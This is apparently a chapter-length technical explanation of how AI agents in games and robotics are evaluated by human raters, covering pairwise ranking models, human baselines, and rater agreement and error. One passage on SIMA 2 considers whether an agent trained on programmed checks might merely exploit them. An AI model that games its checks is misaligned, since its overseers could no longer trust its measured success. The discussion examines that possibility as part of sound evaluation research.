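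The researchers built the human-rated tasks around verbs, combining a list of common English verbs with others that came up during play and in interactive tests of the agents. The tasks range from "turn left" to "compare the crafting cost of antimatter and antimatter housing", which requires specialist knowledge of the game. To "take the pitchfork from the person shoveling hay", the agent has to work out which person the instruction means. The tasks cover more kinds of behaviour than the 16 categories of the Playhouse suite, though a list of verbs does not reflect how often players would ask for each behaviour.

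In commercial games, each agent attempted each task once, and the researchers averaged the results over tasks and over three separately trained copies of the agent. They typically collected five ratings of each video. The Playhouse team had instead given agents ten attempts at each scenario. Extra ratings reduce the effect of one rater's mistake or unusual standard, but researchers need more attempts to measure how consistently an agent succeeds at a particular task.

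*SIMA 2* kept the five ratings per video and used human raters in six games. Its agent is built on Google's Gemini model and can talk with a user, ask clarifying questions and report what it has found. The paper demonstrates these abilities with examples. Its success rates measure whether the agent completes tasks in the game, so a high score from the raters is not evidence that the agent is good at conversation.

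SIMA 2's success rate was about twice that of the first SIMA agent and close to that of human players. The results were similar on tasks rated by humans and tasks checked by code. Part of SIMA 2's training rewarded it for passing programmed checks, and if it had only learned to exploit such checks, its advantage should have been much smaller with human raters. But the two sets contained different tasks, so their similar averages do not show that raters and code would agree about the same episode.

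The first agent's scores in this comparison also differ from those published in 2024 because, according to DeepMind's announcement of *SIMA 2*, the team retested it on a larger and much harder set of tasks. Some of the new automatic checks limit how many actions an agent may take after it has finished, and others require it to complete a sequence of instructions. The 34% from the earlier No Man's Sky test is therefore not a valid baseline for measuring SIMA 2's progress.

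### Comparing agents with people

A success rate of 60% may be poor on an easy test and excellent on a hard one. Researchers often ask people to attempt the same tasks for comparison, but their success rate depends on who they are and the conditions they play under.

On the Standardised Test Suite, the average participant scored about 73%, while experts could reach nearly 100%. Some participants ran out of time or handled the controls badly, and raters sometimes marked acceptable attempts as failures. The team tested more than 500 agents on the suite and raised the score by 24%, until its best agents roughly matched the average participant but were still well below experts.

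The researchers also warn that equal gains in the score may not represent equal progress. An agent might rise from 40% to 60% by mastering the easy and medium scenarios, then stop improving because the remaining scenarios are much harder. They suggest adding scenarios of medium difficulty and releasing new versions of the suite when progress stalls, while still scoring agents on the old versions to keep results comparable.

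Experienced players succeeded only 60% of the time on the No Man's Sky tasks. Abi Raad and colleagues used the same raters for people and agents and did not tell them that some of the videos showed human play. The score was low partly because irrelevant actions at the start counted as failure. For example, one player who was told to recharge a mining beam opened the starship menu first, a mistake most people would probably forgive in everyday use. The researchers add that even a perfect player might not reach 100%, since raters disagree about ambiguous tasks.

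Time limits had a large effect on human scores in *SIMA 2*. The researchers first gave human players the same limits as the agent, some as short as three seconds. Players often failed because they were not paying attention at the start, the system was delayed or the controls required precise movements. The paper therefore also reports human scores without the limits, as an approximate upper bound on performance. Removing the limits raised the human score substantially in combat tasks.

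Human baselines are useful both with and without time limits. The timed score shows how people perform under the agent's test conditions, while the untimed score is closer to measuring whether people can do the task at all. An agent that matches people only under a three-second limit may react faster than they do and still be worse at working out what to do.

The SIMA 2 team wanted to compare the agent, in games it had not trained on, with people who were also new to them, but players learned the basics within two or three tasks. The researchers therefore counted only first attempts by people who had played other video games and had read instructions on the controls. These players succeeded on about 19% of a sample of 16 Minecraft tasks and 32% of 25 tasks in ASKA, a Viking survival game. Code checked the results in both games, whereas a Gemini model scored the attempts in a separate experiment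 in which the agent taught itself to play ASKA. With so few tasks, these human baselines are rough estimates, and they describe people in their first minutes with a game, who would soon improve if they kept playing.

The SIMA team cautions against reading too much into direct comparisons between SIMA 2 and people, because the two often failed for different reasons. People were more likely to run out of time, while the agent was more likely to explore badly. A person and an agent with the same success rate may therefore need very different help. More time would turn many of the human failures into successes, but it may do little for an agent that keeps searching in the wrong place.

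## Comparing two agents and computing a ranking

In a pairwise comparison, a rater judges which of two agents did the same task better, which is often easier than deciding whether one agent succeeded. In *BEDD*, Milani and colleagues ask how to score an agent that completes only part of a task, and how to keep such scores consistent across agents. A rater comparing two videos only has to see which agent came closer, without first setting a standard such as how much of a house counts as a house. One worker compared two attempts at a waterfall that would both have failed under a success-or-failure rule. The worker wrote that one player could not even get up the mountainside, while the other did not finish but at least knew how to move around.

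A vote does not record how well either agent did. Choosing the better of two failures produces the same data as choosing the better of two successes, and a narrow preference counts as much as an overwhelming one. Many votes together show how consistently people prefer one agent, but not how much better it is. For example, a robot arm with a slight but constant tremor could lose every comparison to an otherwise identical arm.

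### From win counts to scores

Some agents meet stronger opponents than others, so a simple count of wins would be unfair. The Bradley-Terry model corrects for this by giving each agent a score. If agent A has score $a$ and agent B has score $b$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$p(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b)}}$$

Agents with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring agent's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. With only two agents, we can also calculate the lead from the results. If A wins 15 of 20 comparisons, its lead is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its wins to its losses, $\ln(15/5) = 1.10$.

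With three agents, the results may not fit together so neatly. Suppose raters compare each pair 20 times:

| Pair | Wins for the first agent | Observed share | Share predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 15 of 20 | 75% | 70% |
| A against C | 14 of 20 | 70% | 75% |
| B against C | 12 of 20 | 60% | 55% |

The comparisons involving B put A 1.10 ahead of B, and B 0.41 ahead of C. A should then be about 1.50 ahead of C and win 82% of its comparisons with C, but it won only 70%. No three scores reproduce all three results exactly. The usual solution is maximum likelihood, which chooses the scores that make the whole set of results most probable. With those scores, each agent's predicted number of wins equals its real total, which is 29 for A, 17 for B and 14 for C. If C's score is 0, A's is 1.08 and B's is 0.22.

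Setting C to 0 was arbitrary. Adding ten to all three scores would change none of the predictions, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. The model fails when an agent wins every comparison, because no finite score is high enough. Researchers usually add a penalty for extreme scores to handle this.

The Elo system, familiar from chess, estimates similar scores one result at a time. After each game, the winner gains as many points as the loser loses, and this number is larger when the result is unexpected. The final scores therefore depend partly on the order of the games. This makes sense for chess players, whose ability changes, but less sense for a fixed set of recorded agents.

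### Scores with an uncertainty

BASALT used TrueSkill, a rating system from Microsoft that became widespread in online games. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, in *TrueSkill(TM)*, extended Elo so that it also tracks the uncertainty of each score and allows for draws. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the model, agent $i$ has a skill that follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. Its performance on a given day is its skill plus random noise with standard deviation $\beta$, and the agent with the higher performance wins. It follows that

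$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{c}\right), \qquad c=\sqrt{2\beta^2+\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. The less certain the two skills are, the larger $c$ becomes and the closer the prediction stays to 50%.

After agent $i$ beats agent $j$, the system raises $i$'s mean and reduces its uncertainty:

$$\mu_i^{\text{new}}=\mu_i+v(t)\,\frac{\sigma_i^2}{c}, \qquad \sigma_i^{\text{new}}=\sigma_i\sqrt{1-v(t)\,\bigl(v(t)+t\bigr)\left(\frac{\sigma_i}{c}\right)^2}$$

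Here $t=(\mu_i-\mu_j)/c$, and $v(t)$ is the standard normal density at $t$ divided by $\Phi(t)$. $v(t)$ is large when the win was unexpected. The loser's mean falls in the same way.

New players start with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 8.33, according to *The Evaluation of Rating Systems in Online Free-for-All Games* (2020). If $\beta$ is half that standard deviation, a first win between two new agents moves the winner's mean to 29.2 and the loser's to 20.8, and both standard deviations fall to 7.2. The winner's predicted chance of winning a rematch is then 76%. If both agents still had means of 25 but many comparisons had reduced their standard deviations to 1, the same win would have moved each mean by only 0.13.

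In TrueSkill, two players draw when their performances differ by no more than a given margin, according to *SelfGoal* (2024), a paper on language agents that uses the system. A draw is therefore evidence that two agents are close in skill.

TrueSkill's uncertainty estimates help when scores are close. *GROOT* (2023) rated a human player and six Minecraft agents with both Elo and TrueSkill and obtained the same order. TrueSkill gave the human 34.2 ± 1.0 and the best agent 29.1 ± 0.9, a clear gap. Two versions of another agent scored 25.8 ± 0.8 and 24.6 ± 0.8, a difference of 1.2. If the errors are independent, the uncertainty of that difference is about 1.1, so their order could easily be due to chance. An Elo table would not show this.

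### How the first BASALT competition chose a winner

In each BASALT match, both agents received the same seed, the number Minecraft uses to generate a world, so they started in the same place with the same surroundings. Contractors then compared the videos. Shah and colleagues report that they needed thousands of comparisons to reach a reasonably stable ranking.

The organisers calculated separate TrueSkill scores for each task, because they expected agents to be good at different things. To combine them, they converted each score $x$ into

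$$\hat{x}=\frac{x-\text{mean}}{\max(\text{sd},\,1)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of all the entries' scores on that task. They then averaged the four results. Dividing by the standard deviation stops a task with widely spread scores from dominating the average. But if all the entries perform about equally, the standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it would turn meaningless differences into large ones. The organisers therefore never divided by less than 1.

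| Task | KAIROS | obsidian | NotYourRL | mina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Waterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.71 |
| Animal pen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.08 |
| House | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Average of the four | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The published scores imply that this floor decided first place. The 11 entries' scores on the house task have a standard deviation of only 0.09. If the organisers had divided by the actual standard deviation on every task, mina's house score of 0.18 would have become about 2, obsidian would have won, and KAIROS would have come fourth.

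The floor was reasonable for the house task because TrueSkill's uncertainty for a single entry was typically around 0.7, far larger than the differences between entries. Its effect on the other tasks is easier to dispute, because the scores for finding a cave and building a pen also had standard deviations below 1. Those two tasks therefore counted for less than the waterfall task, where KAIROS earned nearly all of its points.

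Even with the rule settled, the top three teams were very close, with only 0.12 between first and third place. An uncertainty of 0.7 on each of four tasks gives roughly 0.35 for the average if the errors are independent. Shah and colleagues write that a second evaluation could plausibly put the three teams in a different order. The gap between these teams and the rest, which they considered large, may be less secure than it looks, because by the same rough calculation the difference of 0.50 between third and fourth place is about as large as its own uncertainty. The public leaderboard during the competition, which had fewer comparisons, had a completely different order from the final one.

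Draws were one reason for the noise. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto et al., 2023) reports that raters answered "draw" in 80% of the 2021 comparisons. In 2022, the figure was 28% to 44%, depending on the task. The agents had improved, but the organisers had also replaced a small group of contractors with crowd workers, so either change could explain the difference.

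### Human players in the ranking

The second competition produced the evaluation part of the BEDD dataset. It contains 3,049 comparisons by 65 workers, who spent 273 hours in total, and excludes 417 poor answers that the organisers removed. The workers compared 17 players: the agents of 13 teams, a behavioural cloning baseline, a random agent and two expert humans. The system chose each pair to reduce TrueSkill's uncertainty as much as possible.

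| Player | Average normalised score |
|---|---|
| Expert human 2 | 2.43 |
| Expert human 1 | 2.17 |
| GoUp, the winning agent | 0.73 |
| UniTeam, the runner-up | 0.13 |
| Behavioural cloning baseline | −0.32 |
| Random agent | −1.35 |

The human and random players make the ranking much easier to interpret. GoUp had a clear lead over the other agents but was still 1.44 points behind the weaker human. Without the human and random players, that lead could have been mistaken for near mastery of the tasks. The humans were demanding opponents because both co-wrote *BEDD* and knew exactly what the tasks required.

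Workers also answered more specific questions. Some were factual, such as whether the player had created a waterfall or whether a pen contained two animals of the same type. Others were comparisons, such as who took the better picture, whose house fitted the style of the village and who seemed more human-like. Counting all of these, the dataset contains 27,905 separate judgements. Workers also had to explain their overall choice in at least 100 characters, which helped the organisers find careless answers.

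The answers to these questions can show why an agent wins. GoUp created waterfalls almost as often as the human players, but it did much worse at choosing a location and taking the picture. In the cave task, it was reasonably good at searching likely areas but often failed to find a cave, so Milani and colleagues suspect that its cave detector was the weak point. A developer could act on that diagnosis but could not have got it from the overall score of 0.73.

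Researchers can use the random agent to check the raters. It should do badly on every question except the one about harming the village, because it does too little to cause much damage. If raters gave it good marks for architecture, researchers would have reason to doubt their other answers.

The question about human likeness is harder to interpret because the form did not specify whether the agent should resemble a beginner or an expert, or whether it should resemble a person at a keyboard or a character living in the world. The 2021 competition had a separate prize for human-like behaviour, which KAIROS won with a system that combined learned navigation with hand-written scripts. An agent can therefore seem human to a rater without having learned all of its behaviour from people.

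### Scores outside their pool

The winning scores of KAIROS in 2021 (0.67) and GoUp in 2022 (0.73) are not directly comparable, because a normalised score measures an agent's distance from the average of the players it competed with. The 2021 average covered 11 automated entries. The published scores for 2022 can only be explained if that year's average also included the two humans, who would have raised it.

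For example, if three agents have raw scores of 20, 22 and 24, their mean is 22 and the best agent's normalised score is 1.22. If a fourth agent with a score of 30 enters, the mean rises to 24, and the agent that scored 24 now has a normalised score of zero, although its behaviour has not changed.

Leaving the scores unnormalised would not solve this, because in both Bradley-Terry and TrueSkill the results determine only the gaps between agents, and the zero point is set by convention. Researchers can connect two rankings by including some of the same agents in both and comparing the new entries with the old ones. *BEDD* provides the recordings and world seeds needed to compare a new agent with the existing 17 players in the same worlds.

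Even a well-connected ranking does not show how often an agent succeeds. UniTeam had the best score of any agent in the 2022 cave task, 0.56. Its developers later measured a success rate of about 43% in their own test (Malato, Leopold and colleagues, 2024, *Zero-Shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset*). The same score would have been possible with a success rate of 10% or 80%.

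Their test was also easier in some ways than the competition. They chose worlds they knew contained caves, and counted an episode as a success if an image classifier detected five continuous seconds in a cave. BASALT's rules required the agent to end the episode itself, but this test did not. The agent's success rate under the official rules was therefore probably lower.

### Letting evaluators choose the task

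BASALT could give two agents exactly the same world because Minecraft can rebuild it from a seed. A robot's physical surroundings can't be recreated this way. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) proposed in *RoboArena* that evaluators keep conditions equal only within each comparison and choose everything else freely.

Evaluators at seven universities tried this, all using the same type of robot arm. They compared seven policies, which are trained models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. For each comparison, a central server picked two policies at random. The evaluator arranged some objects, wrote an instruction and ran one policy after the other, restoring the scene in between as closely as possible. The evaluator saw only the policies' network addresses. This blinding was useful because at least one evaluator had helped develop one of the policies.

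After both attempts, the evaluator scored each policy's progress from 0 to 100, chose the better policy and explained the choice in writing. The researchers collected 612 such comparisons.

To create a reference for checking the resulting ranking, the researchers had evaluators run the other five policies on the same task after each comparison and score their progress. This gave seven attempts (rollouts) at each of 612 tasks, or 4,284 in total. The researchers ranked the policies by average progress score, then tested how well different methods could reproduce that ranking from less data.

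### Accounting for the task

Ordinary Bradley-Terry treats all comparisons as if they took place under the same conditions. In RoboArena, one comparison might involve picking up a cup and the next folding a towel. If a task is so easy that both policies complete it, or so hard that neither does, the vote contains little information about which is better in general. A policy that specialises in towels may also beat a stronger all-round policy on towel tasks.

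Atreya and colleagues therefore assume that each comparison belongs to one of $T$ hidden groups of tasks. Their model is

$$p(A \text{ beats } B)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nu_t\,\sigma(\theta_A+\psi_{A,t}-\tau_t)\,\bigl[1-\sigma(\theta_B+\psi_{B,t}-\tau_t)\bigr]$$

The Bradley-Terry formula also uses the function $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. Each policy has an overall ability $\theta$ and an adjustment $\psi$ for each group of tasks. Group $t$ has difficulty $\tau_t$ and makes up a share $\nu_t$ of the comparisons. For each group, the product is the probability that A solves the task and B does not. A fuller version of the model includes a term for ties.

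Suppose that A's ability is 1, B's is 0 and neither has an adjustment. On a task of difficulty 0.5, A alone succeeds 39% of the time and B alone 14%. On a very easy task, with difficulty −4, the figures are 1.8% and 0.7%. The model therefore predicts few decisive results on easy tasks. In both cases, though, A is about 2.7 times as likely as B to be the only one to succeed. Difficulty alone never changes this ratio, so the model needs the adjustments to account for one policy being better with cups and another with towels.

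The tasks have no group labels, so the model alternates between estimating the likely group of each comparison from its result and updating the scores to fit those estimates. The default of 60 groups gives 420 adjustments for seven policies, in addition to the other parameters, which is a lot to estimate from 612 votes. Penalties on large values keep the adjustments small, but the model needs testing on other sets of policies before anyone can be confident that it generally improves on plain Bradley-Terry.

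In this experiment it gave the ranking closest to the reference, ahead of Elo and plain Bradley-Terry. All three did better than a conventional test of 17 standard tasks with 44 episodes per policy. RoboArena had more data in total, but Atreya and colleagues found that its ranking was also better for the same number of episodes.

The comparison with the standard test favors RoboArena because the reference used the same freely chosen tasks as the votes and included the attempts that evaluators voted on. The standard test was used to predict results on tasks it did not contain. The experiment is good evidence that 17 tasks were too few to predict how these policies would do on the wide range of tasks evaluators asked for. It does not show that the evaluators' choices match what people would want from a robot at work or at home.

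### Progress scores and preferences

Evaluators often gave two policies the same progress score but clearly preferred one of them. In one comparison, both policies moved a computer mouse as instructed, but one dropped it on the way and had to pick it up. In another, both took an object out of a bowl, and the evaluator preferred the policy that put it on the table beside the bowl because that seemed more natural. Votes and progress scores disagreed in 11% of comparisons, including some where the evaluator preferred the policy with the lower score.

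Atreya and colleagues recommend reporting both votes and progress scores. Progress scores show how close the winner came to finishing the task, which votes leave out. When evaluators vote, they can also take into account hesitation, clumsiness and odd choices, which a completion scale doesn't measure. A policy that wins most votes but has an average progress of 15 is the best of a weak group. If two policies both average 90 but one wins 80% of the votes, users would probably notice a difference that doesn't appear in the progress scores.

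Averaging the progress scores from the 612 comparisons also reproduced the reference well, which is unsurprising because the reference consisted of progress scores. It also means anything votes add beyond progress counts as an error in this test, so the experiment can show that votes recover a ranking by progress well, but it cannot measure the value of the extra information in them.

### Standard tasks or free choice

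The main argument for standard tasks is that researchers can repeat them. If a new version of a policy does better on the same 17 tasks, the change in the score probably comes from the policy. Researchers can also move only the camera to find out whether its position matters. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that such experiments are difficult in RoboArena. They have also not tested how well the system withstands evaluators who vote at random or try to manipulate the ranking.

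Supporters of free choice reply that physical tests are never as standard as they appear. Lighting, camera angles and even individual robots differ between laboratories, and controlling them takes so much effort that the tests stay small. A policy can then do well by working in just a few familiar scenes. Free choice brings in many more objects, rooms and instructions, and developers cannot prepare for a known list. However, Atreya and colleagues warn that any ranking may become less reliable once developers optimize for it.

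Letting evaluators choose tasks in RoboArena also avoids the worst problem of live sessions in the Playhouse, where people gave weaker agents easier requests. Both policies get the same instruction, and the evaluator writes it before seeing either move. But evaluators still learn over months what robots can generally do. Atreya and colleagues count this as a benefit, because tasks can get harder as policies improve and so still distinguish better policies from worse ones. However, an average progress score of 60 may then reflect harder tasks than a 60 from the year before.

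Letting evaluators choose the tasks seems better for deciding which of several general-purpose robots is best overall, provided the evaluators are varied enough. Researchers need fixed tasks to learn whether a recent change helped or why a policy fails.

### Simulated copies of real scenes

Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobotArena ∞*, tried to combine variety with repeatability. Their software takes a video of a real robot and automatically builds a simulated copy of the scene, including the objects, background and camera position. Researchers can then run any number of policies from the same starting point, or change only the background, the colours or the positions of the objects. Crowd workers watch pairs of videos without knowing which policy is which, choose the better one or declare a tie, and explain their choice.

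The team collected 8,749 comparisons of six policies from independent laboratories and used the Bradley-Terry model to rank the policies. π0 and X-VLA placed highest. Automatic progress scores from a vision-language model gave the same order as the human votes.

The ranking excludes ties, which can make two similar policies look further apart than they are. If A beats B ten times, loses five times and ties 85 times, A's Bradley-Terry lead is $\ln(10/5) = 0.69$. A rater who saw all 100 pairs would probably call the policies nearly equal. In BASALT's first year, excluding ties would have discarded four fifths of the judgements.

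The order also depended on which dataset the scenes came from. The human ranking covers scenes based on Bridge, a dataset researchers commonly use to train such policies. In scenes from another dataset, X-VLA's automatic score was 0%, while RoboVLM, a policy that ranked below it in the Bridge scenes, had the highest, at 19%.

Jangir and colleagues also compared their 70 Bridge scenes with SIMPLER, an earlier benchmark that recreates four scenes from the same dataset. All the policies scored much higher on SIMPLER. The researchers conclude that testing on four selected scenes overestimates what the policies can do, which supports the argument for using varied scenes. But errors in the automatically built scenes could also have lowered the scores, because a policy may fail when a reconstructed object looks or moves differently from the real one.

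The benchmark is only useful if simulated results carry over to real robots, and the evidence that they do is limited. The researchers recreated one task, putting a carrot on a plate, in both settings and tested three policies. Two policies succeeded in both settings, and the third failed in both. This is encouraging, but one task is not enough to show whether all six policies would rank in the same order on real robots.

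## How far raters agree and how often they are wrong

Two raters can agree about an episode and both be wrong. In one task from *AgentRewardBench*, a collection of web agents' episodes with human verdicts, an agent had to navigate to the item on a page "whose image is a desktop screenshot". It picked an item whose picture was a screenshot of a phone, but the human verdict was "success". For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert re-examined 30 episodes from the collection, sampled from the best of those that the original raters had accepted, and rejected eight.

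*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) notes that those raters agreed on 89.3% of verdicts in the one part of the collection where anyone measured agreement. That made them seem reliable, but it did not reveal their errors, because raters can agree on a wrong verdict. To measure accuracy, researchers also need to know which verdict is correct. Eight out of 30 is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 44%, and the expert may have been stricter than most people.

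### Correcting agreement for chance

Raw agreement is the share of episodes on which two raters give the same verdict. Some of it is due to chance. If two raters each marked a random 90% of episodes as successes without watching any, they would still agree on about 82% of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

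Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance. If each rater marks a share $p$ of the episodes as successes, the agreement expected by chance is $p_e=p^2+(1-p)^2$.

Wang and colleagues collected 931 episodes in which agents carried out tasks on emulated Android phones. Nine graduate students judged them, with two to four students on each episode. They could play a video, step through the screenshots and read the agent's reasoning. Before any discussion, pairs of raters agreed on 88.4% of verdicts on average, and 52.8% of the final verdicts were successes. If each rater accepted about that share, chance agreement is 50.2%, and

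$$\kappa=\frac{0.884-0.502}{1-0.502}\approx 0.77$$

Now suppose the agents had been much better, so that raters marked 90% of episodes as successes but still agreed on 88.4%. Kappa would fall to 0.36:

| | 52.8% successes | 90% successes |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50.2% | 82.0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| Episodes that each rater fails, per 1,000 | 472 | 100 |
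| Episodes that both raters fail, per 1,000 | 414 | 42 |

The last two rows explain the drop. When one rater fails an episode, the other also fails it 88% of the time in the first case but only 42% of the time in the second. Raw agreement hides this difference because the raters agree on so many easy successes. Kappa, or the agreement on failures itself, is therefore a better measure of whether raters can find the rare failures of a good agent.

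The same effect makes it risky to compare agents by raw agreement. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, studied long desktop tasks that involve several applications. A second person independently judged 30% of the episodes of three agents:

| Agent | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Share judged complete (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA-72B | 98.6% | 0.86 | about 5% |
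| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 97.7% | 0.88 | about 11% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 89.2% | 0.77 | about 38% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two if both raters had about the same acceptance rate. The kappas are fairly close, even though raters disagreed almost eight times as often about EvoCUA as about OpenCUA. Raters had little to disagree about with OpenCUA because it almost always failed.

### More than two raters

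Cohen's kappa compares two raters. For larger groups, or when different people judge different episodes, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For verdicts such as success or failure, $D_o$ is the share of verdict pairs on the same episode that differ, and $D_e$ is the share expected to differ after randomly shuffling all the verdicts among the episodes.

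In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three annotators marked the points in agents' runs at which someone should intervene. Their marks differed in 27.4% of comparisons, so raw agreement was 72.6%. But chance alone would have produced 28.7% disagreement, because most points in a run need no intervention. Alpha was therefore $1-0.2738/0.2874=0.05$, far below the 0.667 that Krippendorff tentatively suggested as the lowest acceptable value.

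One pair of these annotators had a kappa of 0.35, while another had −0.18, which means they agreed less often than chance. The most active annotator marked 15 points and the least active only six. A single figure for a group can hide such differences, so it helps to report kappa for each pair as well.

### Why published figures are hard to compare

Studies of agents often report a kappa or alpha between 0.75 and 0.95, but their raters worked under very different conditions.

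Discussion between raters affects the agreement rate most. When Wang and colleagues' raters disagreed about an episode, they discussed it and settled on one label. Agreement on the final labels is therefore 100% by construction, and only the 88.4% agreement before discussion is evidence of how people judge on their own.

Raters who work separately can also agree because they started from the same material. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, two people separately reviewed every failed episode, but both started from the same draft written by a language model. If the draft named the wrong cause and neither reviewer noticed, they agreed on the wrong cause. Using drafts was reasonable, since the data contained more than 63,000 steps. But the resulting kappas measure how similarly two people edit a text, which is an easier test than reaching the same verdict from scratch.

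Rubrics, which break a task into a list of criteria, raise agreement in another way. Hu and colleagues' annotators marked each criterion as passed or failed and cited the steps that supported their answer. They also read rules for difficult cases. Under one rule, a criterion that named an application still counted as passed if the agent reached the same result by another route. Two careful people could easily have disagreed about this without the rule, so annotators agree partly because somebody else has already chosen the interpretation.

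Agreement also depends on what raters are asked. For *LocalLSTC* (2026), two annotators looked for several kinds of failure in 185 computer-use episodes. They usually agreed on whether an episode contained any such failure, but chose exactly the same set of labels in only 63.2% of episodes. For *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three people labelled individual actions rather than whole episodes, after an experienced annotator had removed uninformative steps such as waiting or clicking on empty space. The annotators for *Counsel* (2026) rated judgements that others had made about agents, rather than the agents themselves.

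| Study | What people judged | Agreement statistic | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Success of a phone task | κ ≈ 0.77 (calculated above) | Separate verdicts |
| Hu and colleagues | Completion of a desktop task | κ = 0.77 to 0.88 | Separate verdicts with a rubric |
| *LocalLSTC* | Any control failure in an episode | κ = 0.75 | Separate labels |
| *When Actions Go Off-Task* | Type of each action | Fleiss' κ = 0.84 | Separate labels after filtering |
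| *Counsel* | Quality of a judgement | α ≈ 0.78 | Three annotators on sample batches |
| *Failure as a Process* | Labels for each failure | κ = 0.78 to 0.94 | A shared draft |

Fleiss' kappa extends the same correction for chance to three or more raters. The study with the shared draft has the highest value in the table, which is a reason to take the last column into account.

### How often raters are wrong

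To measure accuracy, researchers need a grade that they can treat as correct. In *Trace2Eval* (2026), a study of coding agents, a third person reads two raters' scores and reasons, inspects the agent's work and sets a final grade. The researchers can then measure agreement by comparing the raters with each other, and accuracy by comparing them with the final grade. However, the third person is not independent of the raters. If both raters made the same mistake and explained it persuasively, the third person may repeat it in the final grade, and both raters will then look accurate.

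DeepMind's Playhouse team randomly mixed reference episodes, whose correct verdicts it already knew, into the raters' work. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports that raters achieved close to 90% balanced accuracy on these episodes. Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity (the share of true successes that raters accept) and specificity (the share of true failures that they reject). It is useful because a rater who marks every episode as a failure would have 90% accuracy on a set with 90% failures, but only 50% balanced accuracy.

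The team also wanted to know why people scored lower than expected on its Standardised Test Suite. It reviewed a random sample of 100 human attempts that raters had marked as failures:

| Source | Cause | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Made no attempt | 25 |
| Player | Was imprecise or inattentive | 19 |
| Player | Ran out of time | 13 |
| Player | Could not control the avatar | 2 |
| Rating | Rater was too strict | 15 |
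| Rating | Attempt was ambiguous | 15 |
| Rating | Rater marked a success as a failure by mistake | 11 |

The player caused 59 of the failures and the rating caused 41. Strict raters sometimes failed an attempt because the player had typed something unnecessary in the chat, or because the potted plants in a row were lying on their sides. Most ambiguous cases involved an object's colour, often a shade of pink or off-white, or the number of objects in a room where some were hard to see.

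This has a large effect on the human baseline. An average score of 73% means that raters failed about 27 of every 100 attempts. If the sample is typical, the rating accounts for 41% of those, or about 11 attempts. How much of this to correct depends on which verdicts one is prepared to overturn:

| Verdicts overturned | Average human score |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| Mistakes | 76% |
| Mistakes and over-strict verdicts | 80% |
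| All 41, including the ambiguous attempts | 84% |

With a sample of 100, rating errors could plausibly account for 8 to 14 of the 27 lost points. The review also covered only failures. Raters must have accepted some bad attempts too, and overturning those would lower the score. Correcting only the human score would also be unfair, because raters presumably rejected some of the agents' acceptable attempts as well.

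### What rating errors do to a success rate

The Playhouse researchers conclude that rating errors cause little variance in their results. That is reasonable for random variation, which shrinks as the number of episodes grows. But the errors also bias the score in a predictable direction, and adding episodes does not correct that bias.

Let $p$ be an agent's true success rate, $s$ the raters' sensitivity and $c$ their specificity. Raters accept a share $s$ of the true successes and wrongly accept a share $1-c$ of the true failures, so the observed success rate is

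$$q=p\,s+(1-p)(1-c)$$

If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, this becomes $q=0.1+0.8p$. A perfect agent scores 90%, and an agent that always fails scores 10%. Two agents with true rates of 60% and 50% score 58% and 50%, so a 10-point gap shrinks to 8 points.

For two agents $A$ and $B$ that raters judge equally well, the general result is

$$q_A-q_B=(s+c-1)(p_A-p_B)$$

The factor $s+c-1$ is twice the balanced accuracy minus one. Balanced accuracy alone therefore determines how much a gap shrinks. It does not determine the scores themselves, which also depend on whether raters are strict or lenient:

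| Raters | Sensitivity | Specificity | Agent A (true 60%) | Agent B (true 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 90% | 90% | 58% | 50% |
| Strict | 80% | 100% | 48% | 40% |
| Lenient | 100% | 80% | 68% | 60% |

All three groups have a balanced accuracy of 90% and see a gap of 8 points, but the lenient raters' scores are 20 points higher than the strict raters'. A published success rate is hard to interpret without both error rates, and readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper gives only balanced accuracy.

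Researchers who know both rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

$$p=\frac{q+c-1}{s+c-1}$$

If $s$ and $c$ are both 90%, the correction raises the average human score on the Standardised Test Suite from 73% to 79%. This is close to the 80% that results from overturning the mistaken and over-strict verdicts, although the two estimates rest on different assumptions. The correction also divides the statistical uncertainty by 0.8, which makes it 25% larger, and adds any uncertainty in $s$ and $c$.

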